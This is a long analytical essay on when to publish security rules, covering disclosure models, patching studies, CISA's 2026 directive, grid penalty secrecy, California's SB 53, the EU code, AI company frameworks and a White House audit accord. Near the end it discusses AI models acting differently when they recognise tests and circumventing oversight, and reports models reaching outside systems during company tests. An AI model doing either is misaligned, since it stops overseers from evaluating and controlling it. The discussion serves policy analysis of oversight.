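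Randomness also makes a system harder to certify. An inspector can check a fixed rule by seeing whether the patrol is at gate A. If the rule is to guard A with probability 2/3, an airport that follows it could easily have the patrol there on 57 to 76 days out of 100, so a modest departure from the rule might go unnoticed. The inspector would have to examine the program that makes the random draws and keep a record of every override. The operator could publish the odds but would have to keep upcoming draws secret.

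Every action a random draw can produce also has to be acceptable. An internet sender can choose its waiting time at random from a safe range, although this only partly prevents timed attacks. A patrol can choose which gate to guard at random because it has to leave one unguarded anyway. A train, however, can brake for every emergency alarm. If trains ignored a third of alarms at random, hoaxers would stop fewer trains, but the trains would also ignore a third of the genuine alarms.

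## Published flaws and patching deadlines: what has been measured

Researchers have measured the effects of publishing defensive information most thoroughly for software flaws. People report tens of thousands of flaws a year, and public databases record when each one became known. Some finders publish at once, while others first tell only the vendor, so researchers can compare the two approaches. Nobody has comparable records for train alarms or weapons.

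Once a vendor patches a flaw, the published description endangers only people who haven't installed the patch, but a safety rule usually stays because the system needs it. Microsoft could withdraw four antivirus exemptions for Exchange, for example, but had to keep most of the others. The evidence on flaws therefore probably understates the lasting harm of publishing a dangerous rule, though it does show how quickly attackers and defenders react to publication.

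### Two models of disclosure

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire began with two contradictory sayings: "no security through obscurity", popular among computer experts, and the military's "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

The model rates each factor high or low without giving it a number. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) identifies surveillance as a case where secrecy helps a great deal. People who suspect a wiretap can't easily test for it, because they rarely find out whether anyone overheard a particular call.

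A shop with alarms on three of its four windows shows how much L matters. A burglar who doesn't know which window is unprotected has a one in four chance of choosing it, and a published list would make success certain. But if burglars could try each window without getting caught, they would get in by the fourth try even without the list. The one in four figure assumes that a wrong guess ends the attempt and that burglars don't share what they learn. Neither is usually true of attacks on software, because a program can try again and criminals do share information. Publishing a software flaw can also alert thousands of other users, whereas publishing the list doesn't help the shop's owner, who already knows where the alarms are.

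The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's view that computer and physical security need not differ. Aitel pointed out that people notice a stolen chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. If he is right, the case for disclosing flaws is stronger, because defenders who can't see attacks are less likely to discover the flaws themselves.

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. Testers find the most obvious flaws first. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour of use reveals a security flaw is roughly

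K/t

where K depends on how good the code was at the start. Suppose that hiding the source code makes flaws λ times harder to find. Attackers then work λ times more slowly, but testers without the code have also done only t/λ hours' worth of useful testing. The two effects cancel:

K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t

The table applies this to 10,000 hours of testing, with K set to 1 and λ to 7.

| Who can read the source code | Hours an attacker can expect to search for a flaw |
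|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 |
| Nobody | 10,000 |
| Only testers | 70,000 |
| Only attackers, for example after a theft | About 1,400 |

The third row seems to describe the usual situation of a company that keeps its code private. Anderson replied that outside customers who test early versions without the code soon do far more testing than the company's own staff, so the advantage fades.

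The result assumes that the program has many flaws, that people search for them at random, and that hiding the code slows attackers and defenders equally. Anderson did not expect real systems to meet these conditions. He later complained in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that some readers had taken the theorem as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones.

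One exception favours attackers. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is about 0.1 per cent.

The theorem doesn't apply to a single safety rule. The theorem depends on defenders finding flaws they didn't know about, but the owner of a recovery delay already knows its length. Publishing the rule helps the owner only if outsiders notice a fault in it, as one Beanstalk user did, and the owner acts on the warning.

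### How vendors and attackers responded

Anderson also wrote that vendors often keep quiet about flaws until publicity forces them to act. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. The official notice about the railway brake flaw took 13 years to appear, which suggests that industry bodies can be slow too.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) measured how public disclosure of flaws affects patching, using combined records from the security site SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors. Disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source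 vendors.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, re-plotted the team's records from 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. But if finders report the most severe flaws privately and vendors fix those first, a simple plot will make private reporting look faster than it is. Arora's estimate is more useful for judging the effect of disclosure, though it is based on vendors of more than twenty years ago, many of which had no routine for handling reports.

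*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws that finders had disclosed to everyone with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way, which gives vendors and users time to prepare. According to Bhattacharya's seminar summary, the data came from intrusion detectors at a security provider's clients in 2006 and 2007.

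Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the clients, but it did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was stronger when many flaws became public at around the same time. Attackers may choose busy periods because security staff have too much else to fix. But the data include only detected attacks, so some of the early difference could be because publication helped the provider detect them.

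Together, the studies don't show that either policy is always better. Immediate disclosure gets a patch written 29 days sooner, but it also leads to earlier attacks, and the earlier patch helps only users who install it.

In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's public list of those that attackers have already used, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. These figures come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited by Tenable, a security company.

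*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,007 of the 244,134 flaws published between April 2021 and October 2026 were on the list, or 0.41 per cent. Half of those reached the list within 15 days, but a quarter took 117 days or more. An organisation that waits for a listing avoids a great deal of unnecessary patching but starts late on some of the flaws that matter.

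### Attackers who read the patching rule

Organisations can't patch everything at once, so they need a rule for what to fix first. Analysts usually compare rules by replaying past attacks to see which rule would have left fewer machines exposed. This assumes that attackers would have behaved the same way under either rule. Jiang and colleagues tested that assumption in a simulated game.

Each round of the game has eight invented flaws and lasts eight periods. In each period, defenders can repair only a small share of the exposed machines. Under an "evidence-first" rule, they start with flaws on a public list of those already exploited. Under a "score-first" rule, they start with the flaws that had the highest harm scores at publication. The attacker sees the rule, then decides which flaws are worth developing an exploit (a working method of attack) for. Once an attack is discovered, the flaw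 may be added to the list after a delay.

The paper includes a smaller example with two flaws. Flaw A does more damage per machine but never qualifies for the list, while flaw B affects more machines and does qualify. The attacker gains whatever the defenders lose, minus the cost of each exploit. If an exploit costs 360 points and the defenders follow the current rule of spending most of the budget on listed flaws, the attacker develops only B. The table shows the defenders' losses.

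| Assumption about the attacker | Loss under evidence-first | Loss under score-first |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as under the current rule | 575 (attacks B) | 651 (attacks B) |
| Responds to the new rule | 955 (attacks A and B) | 651 (attacks B) |

In the replay in the top row, evidence-first is better by 76 points. But it neglects A, so an attacker who adds A to an attack on B gains 380 points, slightly more than the exploit costs. Under score-first, adding A would gain the attacker only 229 points, which is less than the exploit costs. Once the attacker responds, score-first is better by 304 points.

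In the full simulation, score-first did better when exploits were cheap and evidence-first when they were expensive, whether or not the attacker responded. At intermediate costs, the attacker's response reversed the ranking. At one such cost, evidence-first was better in replay by 3.0 per cent of the loss under the current rule, but score-first was better by 4.7 per cent when the attacker responded. The ranking changed once the attacker believed that about 43 per cent of organisations had adopted the new rule (plausible range 32 to 54 per cent).

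Such reversals occurred at 3 of the 21 costs tested, but at 12 of the 21 when Jiang and colleagues compared score-first with a rule that ranks flaws by a forecast of which ones attackers will exploit. Attackers moved to flaws that the forecast had ranked low, which made the forecast less accurate. When defenders retrained it after each change, attackers kept switching between flaws and defenders kept following them. A rule that multiplied the forecast by the harm score held up better.

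These counts don't show how often real rankings are wrong, because the costs and the quality of the scores are invented, and the attacker is assumed to know the rule and have no reason to be stealthy. In one test, 30 per cent of organisations adopted a rule and the researchers chose among 11 ways to divide the patching budget. Allowing for the attacker's response reduced the loss by 0.72 per cent compared with the current rule, less than the 2 per cent they had set in advance as the smallest reduction that would matter.

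The model is still useful for showing why scale matters. One company can safely judge its own losses by replay, because attackers won't change their plans for it alone, but a government that imposes a rule on hundreds of organisations can't assume that attackers' plans will stay the same.

### Public deadlines for American agencies

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued such a rule, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, for civilian federal agencies. *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline for each patch according to whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the list of known exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations of these factors.

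| Machine exposed to the internet | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if the flaw is not listed | Deadline if it is listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
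| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

The table shows attackers which flaws may be patched last. An unlisted flaw on an internal machine may stay open until the next major upgrade if the attack is hard to automate, which helps an intruder already inside the network. Attackers also have a reason to use an unlisted flaw sparingly, since a listing can cut the deadline from 60 days to 14. The rule probably adds little incentive, though, because they would want to avoid notice anyway.

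Agencies must patch as soon as they can, and no later than the deadline. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency can also change a deadline by changing the facts it is based on, for example by taking a machine off the internet. An attacker therefore learns the latest date an agency is allowed to patch, but not when it will actually do so.

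CISA says that, for all catalogued flaws, it publishes the answers to every question except the one about exposure, which would let an outsider work out most of what determines the deadline. But VulnCheck, a security company, found the necessary ratings for only 45.8 per cent of flaws. Jiang and colleagues found a rating for automation on 82 per cent of the flaws published since April 2021. Agencies have to assess the rest themselves, and an outsider would have to guess the result.

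Keeping the table secret would be difficult because every civilian agency and many contractors need it. It would also defeat one of CISA's aims. Chris Butera of CISA told AFCEA, an association for defence and communications professionals, that the agency posts its directives publicly so that others can use them as best practice.

If attackers respond to the directive, it has an important advantage over its 2021 predecessor. The earlier directive set deadlines only for listed flaws, which is close to evidence-first. The new one gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous unlisted flaws, even if nobody has yet seen an attack. In the simulations, a rule that used both the list and the scores lost less than the basic evidence-first rule in 201 of 252 settings, though score-first alone sometimes did even better. Jiang and colleagues warn that judging the directive would need evidence from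 real agencies. That evidence doesn't exist yet, because agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to begin meeting the deadlines.

### What cheaper attacks change

AI reduces the cost of turning public material into an attack. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described how AI agents searched the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system whose source code anyone can read. The agents found 948 flaws that let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. They also built working exploits and wrote patches. The whole effort cost $1.2 million.

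The work cost about $1,280 per flaw, including $359 to develop the exploit. Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that it used a model OpenAI had not released. Ordinary criminals therefore could not have repeated it at that price. The attacks also require the attacker to already have some access to the computer. Even so, an organisation that relies on nobody having looked closely at its code is now poorly defended against anyone with a similar model and a few thousand dollars.

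AI models have improved just as quickly at exploiting known flaws. Anthropic tested its models on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since patched. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while the later Mythos Preview produced 181. Users who delay installing a patch are therefore in more danger than before, because the patch helps attackers see what was wrong.

Criminals already use AI agents in real break-ins. CISA reported numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026). It said the tools let attackers target more organisations, faster and by more routes, using the same techniques against the same flaws. Obscurity used to protect many small organisations because studying their systems wasn't worth an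 attacker's time, and this protection weakens as the work takes less time.

Defenders benefit from the same tools. In Anderson's program with a million rare flaws, a defender who ran a billion hours of automated testing instead of a million would find about 63 per cent of the flaws instead of 0.1 per cent. OpenAI's agents wrote patches as well as exploits. But someone still has to check each patch and install it on machines that people are using, and the Verizon figures suggest this was getting slower before the latest tools arrived.

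For now, this probably favours attackers wherever patching is slow. It also weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret for years, because someone else is more likely to find it in the meantime. But a short delay while the vendor prepares a patch is easier to justify, since attackers can use a published flaw almost at once. In Jiang's model, when exploits are easy to develop, there is also more reason to fix the most harmful flaws before anyone has seen an attack.

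Attackers can use the same tools to read a public safety rule or to infer an unpublished one by probing the system, at least where tests are cheap and safe to repeat. Secrecy therefore protects such a rule for less time than it used to. A short delay before publication is useful only if the owner uses it to replace the rule or limit the harm it can cause, because no vendor will supply a patch.

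## What the law makes public: power grids and frontier AI

The agencies that oversee the American power grid first proposed to name utilities that break cybersecurity rules, then withheld almost everything. California and the European Union also had to decide what to make public about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Both want developers to publish how they manage the worst risks, but let them leave parts out.

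### What the grid keeps secret

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the American grid. Under its supervision, a non-profit called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces security standards for important power plants, control centres and transmission equipment. Anyone can read these standards. When a utility breaks one, NERC sends FERC a notice of penalty that describes the violation and the fine.

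Some grid information is secret by law. After the September 11 attacks, FERC created a protected category now called Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), which Congress strengthened in 2015. CEII includes specific engineering, design and vulnerability details that could help someone plan an attack, such as a study of which substations an attacker would have to disable to black out a city. It does not include information that only gives a facility's location. CEII is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. People with a legitimate need can ask FERC for access if they sign a nondisclosure agreement.

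Notices of penalty were a harder case. NERC used to publish them with the utility's name removed but with a description of what had gone wrong. An attacker can do little with only the name or only the description, but an attacker who has both knows where to attack and how.

Requests for records made it harder to keep violators' names separate from descriptions of their weaknesses. FERC (2019) reported an unprecedented number of requests since 2018 for the non-public parts of notices of penalty. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Issue Joint White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019), FERC staff had already released some violators' names. A statement attached to an August 2019 notice (FERC, 2019) acknowledged that naming a violator under the old format might also reveal its weaknesses.

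### From naming violators to withholding everything

On 27 August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed reversing which parts of each notice were public. A public cover letter would give the utility's name, the standard it had broken and the fine, while the description of the violation would be kept secret. The change would not have applied to earlier notices, whose descriptions were already public.

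| | Utility's name | Standard and fine | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old practice | Withheld, but sometimes released on request | Public | Public, with some details removed |
| 2019 proposal | Public | Public | Withheld |
| 2020 policy | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

Utilities objected strongly. The Joint Trade Associations (2019), which included groups for public, cooperative and independent power companies and for large industrial customers, warned that transparency "also can benefit malicious actors", as quoted in Utility Dive. The ISO/RTO Council (2019), whose members run regional grids, supported a balance between security and transparency but wanted changes to the public letter.

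The lawyers Hutchins, Tiao and Eames argued that Congress had already tipped that balance towards security in 2015. They also cited the 2019 paper's own admission that disclosure could increase cyberattacks on the grid.

Transparency campaigners thought the proposal was too cautious. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer group that had intervened in at least six FERC cases on cybersecurity, welcomed the naming of violators but said the proposal did not go far enough. Secure the Grid (2019) objected that withholding the details would prevent statistical analysis. It also said the public, investors, Congress and the states would have too little information to judge the violators or their regulators.

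In September 2020 the two staffs reversed course and decided to treat every such filing as CEII in its entirety. NERC would also stop posting the redacted versions. Morgan Lewis' *FERC and NERC Staff Change Course on Disclosure of CIP Violators* (2020) attributes the reversal to "significant pushback from the regulated community". The change left the public with less information than it had before greater openness was proposed. The policy appears to still be in force in December 2026.

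The staffs wrote that the comments "demonstrate" that disclosure puts the grid at risk. The comments are better evidence that utilities expected harm than that harm had occurred. Utilities know their own systems well, but they also had an interest in not being named. The US Department of Energy had less to lose from publicity, and its *Comments of the United States Department of Energy* (2019) says that the department "generally supports" the 2019 format. The 2020 paper nevertheless cites the department's comments as a source on the risks of disclosure.

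No publicly known attack appears to have begun with a penalty notice. That is weak evidence that the notices were safe, since attackers rarely explain how they chose a target. The campaigners also could not easily show that naming violators improves security. Testing this would require knowing which utilities broke which standards and whether they did so again after publicity, and the 2020 policy withholds those records.

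The cover letter would probably have helped an attacker a little by showing which utilities had been careless about, for example, controlling access to their computers. But investigations take time, and a utility may have fixed the fault before NERC files a notice. The agencies could have published each name only after checking the repair, much as researchers often wait for a patch before describing a software flaw. This would have met much of the objection about exposing unfixed weaknesses, though not the concern that a utility with one weakness probably has others.

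### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

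The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also describe how the developer responds to incidents and protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights has a copy of the model. Developers must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

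SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it approaches each subject but doesn't specify how much detail to give. A developer can therefore leave an operational detail out of the framework without redacting anything. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

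SB 53, as signed, does not require developers to send the unredacted framework to the state. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives other documents, including regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

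The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million in an earlier draft. The law's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that. Employees who assess or manage these risks can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general without retaliation. Such reports may be the most likely way for the state to learn that a redaction conceals a problem.

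SB 53 also has a published limit that a developer could stay under. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A model trained with slightly less falls outside the definition, however capable it is. Keeping the limit secret would be impractical because developers need to know whether the law applies to them. Instead, California has told its technology department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definition.

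### What the European code asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning serious, large-scale ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. The code is voluntary, and providers may show they comply with the act by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. The Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only a few providers.

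A company that signs the code gives its full safety framework and a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets only a summary of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company may leave out of the summary sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its protections less effective.

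The public is therefore entitled to see more in California than in Europe, although the European regulator receives more than its Californian counterpart. A developer that operates in both places could redact a passage in California and still have to show it to the AI Office. Both versions can be based on one framework. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on SB 53.

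### What three companies published

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight companies with the European code in November 2025 and listed published frameworks for five of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI describe their limits quite differently in their frameworks. All three versions predate SB 53, and companies revise their frameworks often.

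| Framework | An example of a threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons such as biological ones | Stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release |
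| xAI (August 2025) | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted test questions | The company does not deploy the model until the rate is lower |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their thresholds in words, so outsiders must trust each company's judgement that a model falls below them. xAI's numerical threshold is easier to check, but only for someone who has the test questions. A company can publish a threshold without publishing the questions, and none of the three publishes its full set of questions or the settings of the filters that detect misuse.

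Anthropic's framework is unusually open about which attackers its protections are not meant to stop. The security standard in the table is meant to stop most criminals and activists from stealing a model, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. An intelligence agency would probably have assumed these exemptions anyway, and the framework doesn't describe how to get in. The statement is more useful to lawmakers and customers, who might otherwise think the model was safe from everyone.

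OpenAI has said publicly that it might loosen its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that the risk had changed, and it would announce any loosening of the requirements. Rival companies are the readers most likely to affect this rule, since a careless release by one of them could lower OpenAI's standard. Critics could not object to the rule if OpenAI had not published it.

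### Whether attackers have used a framework

No documented attack appears to have relied on a published AI safety framework. This doesn't prove that the frameworks are harmless, because they are new and an investigator might not be able to tell what an attacker had read.

But AI frameworks will probably help attackers less than most of the rules in earlier cases. A network defender's declared limits show what the software will do during an attack. An AI framework mostly describes steps a company will take over weeks or months, such as testing a model, delaying its release or adding protections. Someone who wants to misuse a model can learn more by testing it directly, and someone who wants to steal it would look for details of how the company's computers are set up. The incidents that preceded the White House accord were of another kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety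 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models reached outside systems during the companies' own tests.

An AI model could also exploit a published framework, which may end up in its training data. SB 53 requires developers to consider the risk that a model circumvents their oversight. If a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, publishing details of the tests would be riskier than publishing the danger thresholds at which a company promises to act. This is a reason to keep test questions and monitoring methods secret, as companies already largely do, but only a weak reason to hide the thresholds.

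### Auditors under the White House accord

A company can also show its full rules to an auditor instead of the public. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary two-page accord with President Trump, who called it morally binding. It calls for internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

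The accord had no deadlines until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date they are to announce how they will introduce the controls, which should, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

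Desai (2026) criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO* for not defining who may carry out an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the review. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these gaps. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. The signed law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

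| Regime | What the public sees | Who receives the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Grid penalties since 2020 | Nothing about individual cases | FERC and NERC |
| SB 53 | The framework, with any redactions explained | Nobody outside the company as a matter of routine |
| European code | A summary, where necessary | The AI Office |
| White House accord | No publication of audit reports among its four main commitments | The outside auditor, as far as the agreed scope allows |

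### What a redaction can hide

A reader can't tell whether a company blacked out a passage because it would help a thief or because it would show that the company has no good plan. Suppose ten developers all redact the passage on how they would respond if someone stole a model, and seven have sound plans while three have almost nothing. A reader who sees only the redactions has to treat each company as having a 30 per cent chance of being unprepared.

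Suppose an auditor reads all ten passages, approves the seven sound plans and rejects two of the three bad ones. One of the eight approved companies is unprepared, so the chance that an approved company is unprepared falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. The public learns this without seeing any of the plans. If the auditor approves everyone, or the companies leave this passage out of the audit, the figure stays at 30 per cent. The benefit therefore depends on details that the accord leaves open.

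A regulator can do the same job, and companies can't choose a more lenient one. But regulators have their own reasons to keep quiet. Under the grid policy, FERC and NERC know which utilities broke the rules, but outsiders can't judge whether the two bodies dealt with them firmly, which was part of Secure the Grid's complaint. They could publish yearly totals of violations, fines and overdue repairs, so that outsiders could judge the regulators without attackers learning which utilities were involved. SB 53 requires similar anonymised annual reports on AI incidents from January 2027.

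Trade secrets are the most troublesome ground for redaction in SB 53, because they protect a company's commercial interests even when disclosure would pose no security risk. A company could have a legitimate trade secret in how it tests models, but it could also use the label to withhold a passage that would make it look worse than its rivals. Because the company must explain each redaction, readers can at least see that it removed something on commercial grounds, and they could ask why if a rival published the same kind of information.

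The duty to keep the full text for five years is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, when the attorney general may be able to obtain the text in a lawsuit. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to prove that the text it kept is the one it had at the time. The developer could prove this with little effort if it had published a cryptographic fingerprint of the text at the time, as an operator could for a network defender's declaration. Spotting a bad plan before an accident would still require someone outside the company to read the passage.
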